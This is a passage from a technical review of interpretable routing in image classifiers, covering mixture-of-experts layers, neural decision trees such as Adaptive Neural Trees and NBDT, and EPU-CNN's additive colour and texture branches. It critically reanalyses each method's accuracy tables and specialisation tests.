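Pavlitska and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with four residual blocks and replaced one block at a time with a mixture-of-experts layer. Each expert was a residual block with fewer filters, and the gate selected two experts per image. The ordinary network's accuracy was 72.62%. The table shows average accuracies (in %) over three training runs. The brackets show the average number of experts alive under the hard constraints. Under the soft constraints, all experts stayed alive.

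| Experts | Block replaced | Importance loss | KL loss | Relative importance | Mean importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 72.24 | 72.72 | 72.21 (4) | 73.00 (2.3) |
| 4 | 2 | 72.18 | 72.25 | 72.18 (4) | 72.95 (3) |
| 4 | 3 | 71.65 | 71.54 | 72.05 (4) | 72.61 (2.3) |
| 4 | 4 | 71.95 | 71.80 | 73.10 (4) | 72.57 (3) |
| 10 | 1 | 71.51 | 71.32 | 71.60 (5.3) | 72.28 (2) |
| 10 | 2 | 72.76 | 71.87 | 71.51 (5.7) | 72.08 (3) |
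| 10 | 3 | 71.47 | 71.43 | 70.82 (6.7) | 72.05 (3.3) |
| 10 | 4 | 71.61 | 71.99 | 72.84 (10) | 73.09 (3.7) |

Only seven of the 32 variants beat the ordinary network, although the paper's table also highlights three that did worse. The largest gain is 0.48 points, which could be due to chance because it is the best of 32 results. The layers therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.8 points, but there is no good evidence that they improve it.

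The researchers conclude that hard constraints favour accuracy and soft constraints favour specialisation. Averaged over the eight rows, accuracy is 71.9% with either soft constraint, 72.0% with the hard constraint on relative importance and 72.6% with the hard constraint on mean importance. The advantage comes almost entirely from the mean importance constraint, which lets most experts go unused. With ten experts in the first block, expert use is almost as uneven as it can be when two experts run for every image, so nearly all images must have gone through the same two experts. This leaves no separate pathways to interpret.

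However, a trade-off is not inevitable. Relative importance in the last block gave the highest accuracy in the table, 73.10%, with all four experts alive and nearly equal in importance.

### Flowers, sea animals and furniture

To find out what the experts specialised in, Pavlitska and colleagues averaged the gate's weights over the test images of each class. With the importance loss and the layer in the last block, these classes had the largest weights:

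| Expert | Classes and average weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | mountain 0.86, dolphin 0.86, shark 0.80, sea 0.79, whale 0.79 |
| 2 | leopard 0.78, forest 0.75, porcupine 0.72, tiger 0.64, mushroom 0.63 |
| 3 | poppy 0.80, orange 0.79, rose 0.76, tulip 0.71, sunflower 0.71 |
| 4 | chair 0.85, cockroach 0.85, telephone 0.65, lamp 0.64, bottle 0.63 |

Similar groups of flowers, sea animals, trees and furniture appeared with other gates and constraints. The training labels don't group poppies and tulips together as flowers, and the balancing losses don't use labels, so training didn't directly reward the gate for forming these groups. This makes them better evidence than the clusters in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, where a loss trained the gates to reveal the class.

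The names of the groups are less certain, since the "sea animals" group includes a mountain and the "furniture" group includes a cockroach. Expert 1 may instead respond to large blue areas and expert 4 to single objects on plain backgrounds. In the first block, the gate did sort images mainly by their dominant colours, for example by sending oranges, roses and apples to the same expert. The table also lists only five classes per expert, while four experts share 100 classes.

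### Testing the experts one at a time

These lists show which inputs reach an expert but not what the expert does with them. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) similarly criticises the whole field for mostly analysing how often experts are active and how evenly the gate uses them.

Pavlitska and colleagues gave all the weight to a single expert, ran the test images through the network, and repeated this for each expert. They then compared each expert's accuracy on each class with the weight the gate normally gave it for that class. The correlation was 0.87 when training used the importance loss and 0.58 when it used the relative-importance rule.

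The difference matters because the lists of classes look equally tidy in both cases. Under the relative-importance rule, one expert received 96% of the weight for chairs and another received 86% for poppies. The experts' abilities differed less from class to class than these weights did, so the division of inputs was clearer than the division of skills. These results are the best support for the claim that soft constraints favour specialisation.

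The test is an intervention, since it sends flowers to the furniture expert as well as to the flower expert, but it has several weaknesses. An expert that sees mostly flowers during training will be best at flowers, so some correlation was almost certain. The paper reports correlations but not how far accuracy on roses falls when the furniture expert handles them. The test also gives a single expert all the weight, which differs from the mixtures of two that the layers were trained on.

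They did not run the necessity test, which would remove one expert while leaving the gate free to use the other three. Even without the flower expert, the network might still recognise a rose, because a connection carries the layer's input around the experts to its output. They also did not compare the gate's choices with random ones. The full layer was at least as accurate as its best single expert in 73 of the 100 classes, which suggests that mixing usually helps but doesn't show that the choice of experts matters.

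*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) intervenes on single experts, but in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. It reports that experts specialise more in particular classes as the number of experts grows.

### Object sizes in RetinaNet

The second set of experiments used RetinaNet, a network that draws a box around each object in a photograph and names its class. RetinaNet searches five feature maps, from P3, the finest, which is for small objects, to P7, the coarsest, which is for large ones. Pavlitska and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 backbone fixed and replaced the parts that predict boxes and classes with mixture-of-experts layers, each with four experts, two of them active at a time.

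They trained the networks on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes, and measured mean average precision, which rewards correct classes and closely fitting boxes. The ordinary network scored 35.0%:

| Starting weights of the experts | KL loss | Importance loss | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.7% |
| Copied from the ordinary network, with noise | 35.1% | not reported | 34.4% |

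The results omit the mean-importance rule because too many experts died. A gate shared by the box and class predictions scored 33.4%. According to the text, both versions with copied weights beat the ordinary network, but the table shows this only for the KL loss, by 0.1 points. The hard constraint also has only a tiny advantage with random starting weights, and it does worse with copied weights. These experiments therefore don't support the claim that hard constraints favour accuracy.

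The experts specialised in objects of different sizes. With the KL loss and random starting weights, two of the box experts received 99.8% of the weight on the finest map, and the other two received 99.9% on the coarsest. One class expert received 90% of the weight on the coarsest map and none on the finest. When used alone on all the maps, it classified objects clearly worse than the others did, which is evidence that it had specialised.

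However, RetinaNet had separated objects by size before the gate received them. The gate only had to recognise which map it was processing, so the result is weaker evidence of what experts can discover than the groups of flowers and sea animals are. Copying the weights raised precision but made the division between sizes less clear. Pavlitska and colleagues take this as another sign of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A simpler explanation might be that all four experts began as nearly the same network.

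### Sending parts of an image to different experts

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the gate made one choice for the whole image. Later designs make a separate choice for each region, so one image can use several sets of experts. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, tested this in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with one expert active at each position. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with and without earlier training on a larger set of images:

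| Network | Ordinary | With experts | Ordinary, more data | With experts, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (smallest) | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B (largest) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 85.8% | 85.7% |

More data helped the two smaller networks benefit from experts, but the pathways were not easy to interpret. With eight experts in a layer, about six contributed to an average image. In the largest network, some experts processed the borders of the image and others the centre, regardless of what the image showed. Videau and colleagues attribute this division to the local nature of convolution.

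Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, applied regional routing to street scenes, where the network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They divided a late feature map into a 3×3 grid, and the gate chose two of eight experts for each cell. On the Cityscapes dataset, the IoU averaged over the classes rose from 51.8% to 55.7% for a small network called ENet, but fell from 64.9% to 63.9% for U-Net with the same balancing loss.

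When they trained the networks without a balancing loss, the gate collapsed onto one dominant expert, yet ENet still scored 55.7%, so its improvement didn't depend on dividing the work between experts. Three of the other five networks did worse than their ordinary versions after collapsing, so balanced use of experts seems to matter for some architectures. *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023) also found that several specialised experts, chosen for each image, were consistently more accurate than an ensemble with just one.

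Adding a second mixture-of-experts layer usually hurt the segmentation networks. ENet's score dropped to 36.5% with two such layers, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The smallest ConvNeXt, by contrast, lost only 0.3 points with experts in every second layer. But in the segmentation networks, as in the 2022 experiments, the explicit part of the pathway is effectively a single step.

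### One expert, one subject?

Calling experts "flower expert" or "furniture expert" assumes that each has one coherent subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested the same assumption in two language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many narrow features, and found the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would be active. They then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features would fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 17. The experts averaged 11.3 groups in one model and 10.8 in the other.

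Lasy and colleagues suggest that balancing losses are partly responsible. If a small batch contains mostly medical text, a loss that penalizes unequal use forces the gate to spread this text over all the experts. The same could happen with images if a batch contained few kinds of picture, though random batches of CIFAR-100 are more varied. Lasy and colleagues also argue that unrelated topics interfere with each other less than similar topics when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together. In both vision and language, some sharing is unavoidable when there are many more topics than experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* reports a vision transformer with 32 experts, one of which processed alligators, limousines and a quilt.

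*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports more favorable results. It generated a description of each expert in several language models, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The two results are compatible if a good description can list several unrelated subjects. For example, an expert for "sea animals and mountains" would be predictable without having a single subject.

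### Paths through modules in any order

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025) extended routing from single layers to almost the whole network. Its main vision model has 18 modules and 11 routing steps. At each step, a router sends each image patch to any one of the 18 modules, including those the patch has already visited. This allows up to 18¹¹ paths, or about 6 × 10¹³.

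The modules are transformer blocks that can be applied in different orders, whereas a convolutional expert has a fixed place in the network and processes each input separately. Attention in a transformer block also lets patches in the same module exchange information, so a patch's path shows where it was processed but not everything that influenced it.

Cowsik and colleagues left out load balancing to see what structure would develop. They describe the model's ImageNet accuracy as competitive with an ordinary vision transformer's. Common paths collected patches with general features, such as edges or flat areas of colour, while rare paths collected patches showing specific things, such as brass instruments or puzzle pieces. Some paths collected patches along the boundary between an object and its background.

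They also examined a network with random weights, a control that most studies of pathways lack. Its paths grouped similar patches too, but only nearly identical ones with the same superficial features. Path frequencies followed the same pattern in both networks, with the 100th most common path occurring about a tenth as often as the 10th. That pattern is therefore not evidence of learning, though the trained network's groups of brass instruments and puzzle pieces probably are.

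To see how much information the paths contain, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until its patches were likely to follow the same paths as those of a real photograph. Matching the first three steps produced edges and textures, and matching the next three produced areas of light and dark. Recognisable objects appeared from the seventh step. The network classified the image generated from a hummingbird's paths as a hummingbird, and the one from a Welsh springer spaniel's paths as a papillon, another breed of dog. It classified the one from a bell pepper's paths as a spotlight, although the peppers were recognisable. Each generated image supplied both the paths and the visual content, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the classification.

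## Tree-structured convolutional networks

A tree with four end nodes, or leaves, has only four possible paths, compared with trillions in the design by Cowsik and colleagues. Each image starts at the top node, the root, and moves down one branch at a time to a leaf, which gives the answer. A photograph of a cat might take the "animal" branch at the root and then the "pet" branch below it. A person could check each choice separately and see which one led to a wrong answer.

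*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes trees that form a hierarchy of classes from "expert" trees, whose leaves are classifiers. A leaf of an expert tree can still choose among several classes, like an expert in the previous section.

### Routers, convolutions and classifiers

In *Adaptive Neural Trees*, Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018) built expert trees from convolutional layers. At each inner node, a small convolutional network called a router outputs the probability of going left. The branches contain "transformers", which in this design are convolutional layers that process the image further. At each leaf, a linear classifier called a solver outputs a probability for every class. Each path from root to leaf is therefore a complete convolutional network, and two paths share the layers above the point where they separate.

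The training data determine the shape of the tree. Growth starts with one transformer and one solver. The procedure then takes one leaf at a time and tries both adding a router, which splits the leaf in two, and adding a transformer, which deepens the branch above it. It trains only the new parts and keeps the change with the lower loss on held-out images, if that loss beats the best so far. When neither change helps at any leaf, a refinement phase trains the whole tree together.

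### One path or all of them

The tree's full prediction averages the solvers, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l} \pi_l(x)\, p_l(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_l(y \mid x)$ is the solver's prediction at leaf $l$, and $\pi_l(x)$ is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there. Suppose that a tree with two levels of routers processes the cat photograph. The probability of going left is 0.6 at the root, 0.7 at the left node and 0.9 at the right node:

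| Leaf | Path | Probability of the leaf | Solver's probability of "cat" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.168 |
| B | left, right | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| C | right, left | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| D | right, right | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 |

The products add up to 0.58, so the average over all leaves gives "cat". That is correct in this example, but no single path explains it. Following the likelier branch at each node instead leads to leaf A, where the probability of "cat" is only 0.4, so the answer is "car".

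The two methods give nearly the same result when the routers assign almost all of the probability to one branch. If the probability of going left were 0.98 at the root and 0.97 at the left node, leaf A would have a probability of 0.95. The average for "cat" would then be 0.41, compared with A's own 0.40.

Training uses the average, so following a single path means switching from soft choices to hard ones for testing. Veit and Belongie had got worse results from such a switch, but in the three trees that Tanno and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 it cost almost nothing, because most routers had become confident:

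| Tree | Accuracy, all leaves | Accuracy, single path | Accuracy, least likely leaf | Weights on a single path | Operations on a single path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.69% | 91.68% | 25.72% | 1.0 of 1.4 million | 243 of 254 million |
| B | 90.85% | 90.82% | 10.26% | 0.6 of 0.9 million | 149 of 163 million |
| C | 90.69% | 90.66% | 2.48% | 0.5 of 0.7 million | 61 of 66 million |

Running a single path skips about 30% of the weights but only 4% to 9% of the computation. Most of the trees learned a few layers of features before splitting, so every image probably goes through much of the same computation.

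The largest tree correctly classified 40 more of the 10,000 test images than All-CNN, an ordinary convolutional network with the same number of weights, which reached 91.29% under the same training conditions. ResNet-110, with 1.7 million weights, reached 93.57%. The evidence that branching itself helps is stronger for handwritten digits. The smallest digit tree used about 8,000 weights per image and had an error rate of 1.68%. A single path from that tree, which Tanno and colleagues widened to the same number of weights, had an error rate of 3.55%.

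### Answers from the wrong leaf

To test whether the route matters, Tanno and colleagues took the prediction from the leaf that the image was least likely to reach (fourth column of the table). Like the single-expert test of Pavlitska and colleagues, this changes the route but not the image. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 26%, compared with 10% for guessing. A leaf that mostly receives images of vehicles during training learns to predict vehicles, so it can do worse than chance on animals.

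The leaves are clearly not interchangeable, but the test uses the worst leaf for each image, and that leaf may perform poorly on all images. Refinement left one leaf of an example tree with only 0.09% of the validation images. The average accuracy over all the wrong leaves would be a fairer measure.

After training, Tanno and colleagues named the nodes by the classes that reached them. One tree separated natural from man-made objects and then road vehicles from other vehicles, although no loss rewarded such groupings. They caution that the best structure for a task may not match human intuition. They did not test whether the names held for unfamiliar kinds of image, so a router that separates vehicles from animals might be responding to straight edges.

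### Routes that merge again

In a binary tree, an image sent down the wrong branch cannot return to the right one, and the number of nodes can double at every level. A decision jungle avoids both problems by letting branches merge. *Towards Discriminative and Interpretable Network* (Baek, Kim and Kim, 2017) treats an ordinary convolutional network as a decision jungle. Each feature map is a node, the filters between maps are the branches, and an image takes a "soft route" through all the maps that are not zero.

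To make these routes differ between classes, training adds two costs in most layers. Let $A_{hj}$ be the total response of map $j$ to the images of class $h$ in a batch. With $R$ maps and $C$ classes, the routing cost is

$$-\frac{1}{RC}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\sum_{h=1}^{C}\left(A_{hj} - \bar A_j\right)^2$$

where $\bar A_j$ is the map's average over the classes. The cost falls as each map responds more unevenly. A network could achieve this by responding to some classes and ignoring the rest, so a balancing cost penalizes differences between the classes' total responses. With two maps and two classes, the costs are:

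| Map 1 (cat, car) | Map 2 (cat, car) | Routing cost | Balancing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | −4 | 16 |

Both costs disappear after training. The finished network has no routers or gates and exactly as many weights as before, but it also skips no filters. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Decision jungle |
|---|---|---|
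| Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds), AlexNet | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, VGG-16 | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Caltech-101 (101 categories), AlexNet | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Caltech-101, VGG-16 | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| Multi-PIE (faces), AlexNet | 88.98% | 88.04% |

On the faces, accuracy rose to 91.35% when the routing cost also used labels for face direction. The gain on CIFAR-100 may come partly from extra data, because the table cites the network's original paper for the ordinary network's accuracy, whereas Baek and colleagues started from ImageNet weights.

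The improvements are surprising because rewarding class selectivity reduced accuracy in all four networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested. The ImageNet starting weights or the balancing loss might explain the difference.

Baek and colleagues also used the Network Dissection approach to score how well the maps matched labelled concepts. On the pet photographs, the average score rose from 0.212 to 0.254 for AlexNet and from 0.272 to 0.316 for VGG-16. This supports the claim that the units became more meaningful, but the team did not switch off any routes to test whether the predictions depended on them.

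*Conditional Information Gain Trellis* (2024) also lets routes merge, but it adds a routing network that selects which parts of the convolutional network to use for each image. It reports higher accuracy than unrouted networks that need more computation. Its evidence that the routes are meaningful is a set of charts showing which classes take which route, but training directly rewards such groupings, as it does the clusters in the decoupled networks.

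### A tree in place of the last layer

In an Adaptive Neural Tree, images of a cat and a car can pass through different convolutions. In a decision jungle, the same filters process both images, though different feature maps should become active. Neural-Backed Decision Trees (NBDT; Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) leave the filters and their connections unchanged. All images go through the same convolutional layers, and only the final decision follows a path.

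The tree comes from the last layer of a trained network, which has one list of weights per class. A clustering procedure repeatedly joins the classes or groups with the most similar weights until a single tree contains them all. Each leaf is one class, and each inner node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it. To choose between two branches, the network calculates a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along the path from the root to its leaf.

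Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the class scores, so the ordinary scores are enough to calculate the whole tree. Suppose they are 4.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog", 3.1 for "car" and 2.9 for "truck". The "animal" branch then scores 2.5 and the "vehicle" branch 3.0:

| Class | Probability at the root | Probability at the next node | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.38 (animal) | 0.95 | 0.36 |
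| Dog | 0.38 (animal) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Car | 0.62 (vehicle) | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Truck | 0.62 (vehicle) | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Hard inference follows the more likely branch at each node and ends at "car". Soft inference, which Wan and colleagues prefer, compares the path probabilities and predicts "cat". Soft inference can recover from an uncertain early choice, but when it does, the path used as its explanation starts with the less likely branch.

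The tree also adds little to the network's calculation. In this example, the "animal" node has no detector of its own, since its score is just the average of the cat and dog scores. The path reorganizes the class scores but doesn't show which filters produced them.

An ordinary last layer is not trained to separate groups of classes, so Wan and colleagues add a tree supervision loss:

$$\text{loss} = \beta\,\text{CE}(\text{ordinary prediction}) + \omega\,\text{CE}(\text{path probabilities})$$

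The weight $\omega$ starts at zero because the tree is of little use until the class weights are meaningful. It grows during training while $\beta$ declines. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 tree with soft inference reached 77.09% accuracy with this loss and 61.93% without it.

### Accuracy with and without the tree

The tree supervision loss can be used with an ordinary last layer too, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training from that of the tree:

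| Dataset and backbone | Ordinary network | Tree loss, ordinary last layer | Tree, soft | Tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.97% | not reported | 94.82% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 97.62% | not reported | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | 61.60% |
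| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

With soft inference, the tree is about as accurate as the ordinary network or slightly better, but nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the training loss. On TinyImageNet, replacing the ordinary last layer with the tree lowers accuracy by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 0.8 for WideResNet. The ResNet-18 tree also has a lower TinyImageNet figure in the appendix, 63.77%, which would put it below the ordinary network.

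In hard inference, the path is the actual sequence of choices. It scores more than three points lower on TinyImageNet than an ordinarily trained WideResNet. *MYOPIA* (2026) reports that choosing one branch at a time also causes a severe loss in vision-language models.

On full-size ImageNet, the tree with an EfficientNet backbone reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the ordinary network. The tree therefore made about 315 more errors in 50,000 images, although the abstract says that the trees match or outperform modern networks on this dataset. With ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 60.76% to 61.26%, but that baseline is nine points below the 69.76% that the CSG and decoupling papers list for the same architecture.

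The shape of the tree also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a tree taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, reached 74.08%, three percentage points lower than the tree built from the network's weights. Wan and colleagues suggest that the WordNet tree is less accurate because it groups classes by concept rather than by appearance. For example, WordNet groups birds with cats, but photographs of birds and planes both tend to show sky.

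### Testing the names of nodes

Wan and colleagues use WordNet to name the nodes after training. Each node gets the name of the closest ancestor shared by all the classes under that node, so a node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal". They acknowledge that WordNet lacks many of the properties that the classes in a group seem to share, such as a cylindrical shape or a blue background.

A name obtained in this way describes the classes under a node but not necessarily what the node responds to. To check, the researchers collected images of classes that the network had never seen and recorded whether the node sent them to the branch its name predicts. An elephant, for example, should take the "animal" branch. These are the results for a ResNet-18 tree trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on TinyImageNet:

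| Choice | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

Few designs in this field have faced such a direct test of their labels. The animal-or-vehicle node does much better than the 50% expected from choosing between two branches at random, but the placental-or-vertebrate node barely exceeds that level. The second node's labels also overlap, since all placental mammals are vertebrates.

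The comparison with the ordinary network is biased towards the tree in the last three rows. A carnivore-or-ungulate node can only output one of those two groups, whereas the ordinary network can also output "frog" or "truck", which belong to neither. The first row does not have this bias, because every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle. The node is still 8.7 points ahead in that row.

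The branch names are incomplete descriptions, because the choice between animals and vehicles also depends on water, colour and texture. The tree sent 88% of seashore photographs to a branch for vehicles with blue surroundings and classified most of them as "ship". It classified 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often as dogs.

The names can also vary with the network. A WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave a tree that separated all animals from all vehicles, but a smaller residual network with 93.64% accuracy grouped frogs, cats and airplanes together. Wan and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks give more sensible trees, though they base this on only two networks.

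*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) gives an example of a node name that doesn't fit. It builds trees by clustering the average internal outputs for each class, then names each inner node after the closest entry in a bank of concepts. One node covered birds and deer but was automatically named "avifaunal", which means "relating to birds".

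### What people made of the paths

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In their first survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's decisions and in 87 when they saw heat maps with class probabilities. The paper describes this as nearly three times better, but guessing would give about 200 correct responses. People therefore did only slightly better than chance with the tree and worse than chance with the heat maps. The tree's score was low partly because the survey hid the last decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

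The second survey used heavily blurred images and showed people two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the ordinary network with a heat map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, but 52% of responses followed the tree and 28% followed the ordinary network. In the third survey, the two models gave the same answer. Of the people who preferred one explanation, 65.9% chose the tree's, and this rose to 73.5% when the answer was wrong.

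The researchers interpret both results as greater trust in the model, but by their own definition of interpretability, trust that is highest for wrong answers is a poor sign. A tidy path such as "animal, mammal, cat" may make a mistake more convincing.

### Giving nodes a meaning in advance

Another approach is to make each node interpretable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* describes trees that choose a branch by comparing the image with a learned pattern, or prototype. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) presents a tree in which a person can look at the prototype at each node. It reports that most prototypes were semantically relevant and that five trees together approached the accuracy of the best uninterpretable models on images of birds and cars. A viewer still has to guess whether a patch of a bird's wing matters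 for its colour, texture or shape.

*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) fixes the hierarchy of the CIFAR-10 classes before training. Hard routers send each image through a graph on top of a ResNet-18, and each node it visits adds different amounts of evidence for each class. The visited nodes therefore determine the answer by construction. But they all use the same image features, so a node labelled "animal" could still rely on grass or sky.

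*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes a tree that runs on the outputs of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A language model generates descriptions of the classes, and the method limits each node to a small selection of them. The node selects a branch according to how well the image matches those descriptions.

Wang and Paschke's trees address a weakness of models that use one long list of concepts for all classes. Such a model might recognise cats partly from its scores for "doors" or "body paint", and with enough concepts it can remain accurate even if they are random words. Wang and Paschke therefore compared meaningful concepts with random ones. They report that their trees matched the accuracy of single-list models with meaningful concepts but gained less accuracy from random ones.

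## Parallel branches with separately readable contributions

The nodes in most of these trees share one set of image features, so a node named "animal" may respond to grass. Restricting a unit's input limits what it can respond to. *E Pluribus Unum Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dimas, Cholopoulou and Iakovidis, 2022) introduced EPU-CNN, which gives each branch of a network a different version of the image, such as its colours or its fine detail. Unlike a mixture-of-experts layer, which runs only selected sub-networks, EPU-CNN runs every branch for every image. It keeps the branches separate until it adds up their outputs.

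Adding the branches' outputs together comes from the generalised additive model, a statistical method that sums a separate function of each input. For example, a model of house prices might start from an average price, add 40,000 for the floor area and subtract 10,000 for the building's age, and these figures would fully account for the prediction.

### One branch for each visual property

All the branches of an EPU-CNN are copies of the same base network, but each has its own weights. Dimas and colleagues chose four inputs, following the theory that human vision encodes colour and light as opposed pairs:

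| Branch | Input |
|---|---|
| Green–red | How green or red each pixel is |
| Blue–yellow | How blue or yellow each pixel is |
| Light–dark | A blurred greyscale image that keeps only the larger areas of light and dark |
| Coarse–fine | The finest detail of the greyscale image, mainly edges |

Each branch $C_i$ turns its input $I_i$ into a single number between −1 and 1. The network adds these numbers to a learned constant $\beta$, and a sigmoid converts the total into a probability:

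$$p = \sigma\Big(\beta + \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i(I_i)\Big)$$

Training adjusts all the branches together to reduce the error of the joint prediction.

Suppose that a network with three branches has to tell apples from bananas, with positive numbers favouring "apple". A photograph of a red apple in someone's hand might give these values:

| Term | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.1 | 0.1 |
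| Green–red | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| Blue–yellow | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Coarse–fine | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the network predicts "apple" with a probability of 62%. Without the green–red branch, the total would be −0.4 and the probability of "apple" 40%, so the network would predict "banana". The effect of setting a branch to zero follows from the sum, so there is no need to run the network again.

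However, the contributions are added before the sigmoid, so their effect in percentage points depends on the other terms. If those terms sum to 2, the same 0.9 raises the probability only from 88% to 95%. The limits on each branch also cap the network's confidence, so with four branches and a constant of zero, the probability cannot exceed 98.2%.

### Accuracy with separate branches

The main experiments covered seven tasks with two classes each. One used Banapple, a set of banana and apple photographs that the researchers collected from Flickr. Three used endoscopic images (800 to 4,000 per dataset) to separate normal tissue from abnormal, and three used 8,200 to 9,000 images each to separate two kinds of skin lesion. Dimas and colleagues built EPU-CNNs from five base networks and compared each with its base alone. The averages below are calculated from their results for the seven tasks:

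| Base network | Average AUC, base alone | Average AUC, EPU-CNN | Tasks where EPU-CNN was better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network I | 0.931 | 0.930 | 3 / 0 / 4 |
| Small network II | 0.934 | 0.933 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| VGG-16 | 0.896 | 0.909 | 3 / 2 / 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0.836 | 1 / 0 / 6 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 5 / 0 / 2 |

EPU-CNN was better in 16 comparisons and worse in 16. This supports the claim of comparable performance, except for ResNet-50, where separate branches lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.12 in six of the seven tasks. The apparent gain for DenseNet-169 comes mostly from one task, distinguishing carcinomas from moles, where the ordinary DenseNet-169 reached only 0.76 and the two small networks reached at least 0.90. Without that task, the averages are 0.907 and 0.902.

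An EPU-CNN with four branches also has about four times as many weights as its base network. The researchers did not compare it with an ordinary network of the same size, a comparison that Chen and colleagues did make for GaterNet.

TT, the interpretable model compared with EPU-CNN, marks the important regions of an image. It was built on VGG-16, and the EPU-CNN with the same base had a higher AUC in six of the seven tasks.

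In the journal version, Dimas, Cholopoulou and Iakovidis (2023) also reported results on datasets with more than two classes. The EPU-CNN based on small network II reached 93.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly two points below the ordinary ResNet-18 in the PICNN and NBDT papers. On photographs of healthy and diseased bean leaves, it reached 92.32%, which was higher than the networks they compared it with.

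### Does a branch reflect its name?

Dimas and colleagues first checked the signs of the contributions on Banapple. They reasoned that apples and bananas differ in all four properties, so all four branches should be positive for an apple and negative for a banana. The score is the average intersection over union of the expected and actual signs. Under the usual definition, three correct signs out of four would score 3/5, and random signs would average about 37%. The best EPU-CNN scored 72.6%, and the one based on ResNet-50 scored 62.9%.

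This test shows that the branches often agree with the class, but not that they use the properties they are named after. Four branches that all received the same greyscale image could pass it. It also penalises a colour branch for faithfully using colour, since a green–red branch should not be expected to favour "apple" when the apple is green.

Edited photographs are better evidence. When the researchers reshaped an apple to look like a banana, the coarse–fine branch switched to "banana" while the light–dark branch still favoured "apple". When they also coloured most of it yellow but left a red patch, the blue–yellow branch favoured "banana" and the green–red branch favoured "apple". In an endoscopic image, replacing the abnormal region with normal tissue moved the green–red branch from "abnormal" to "normal". These are single examples, but the colour branches responded as expected from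 their names. The coarse–fine branch responded to shape rather than texture, because it receives an image of edges, and these include an object's outline.

The journal version also reports the AUC for every combination of branches, including these:

| Branches | Banapple | Endoscopy | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green–red only | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Blue–yellow only | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
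| Coarse–fine only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
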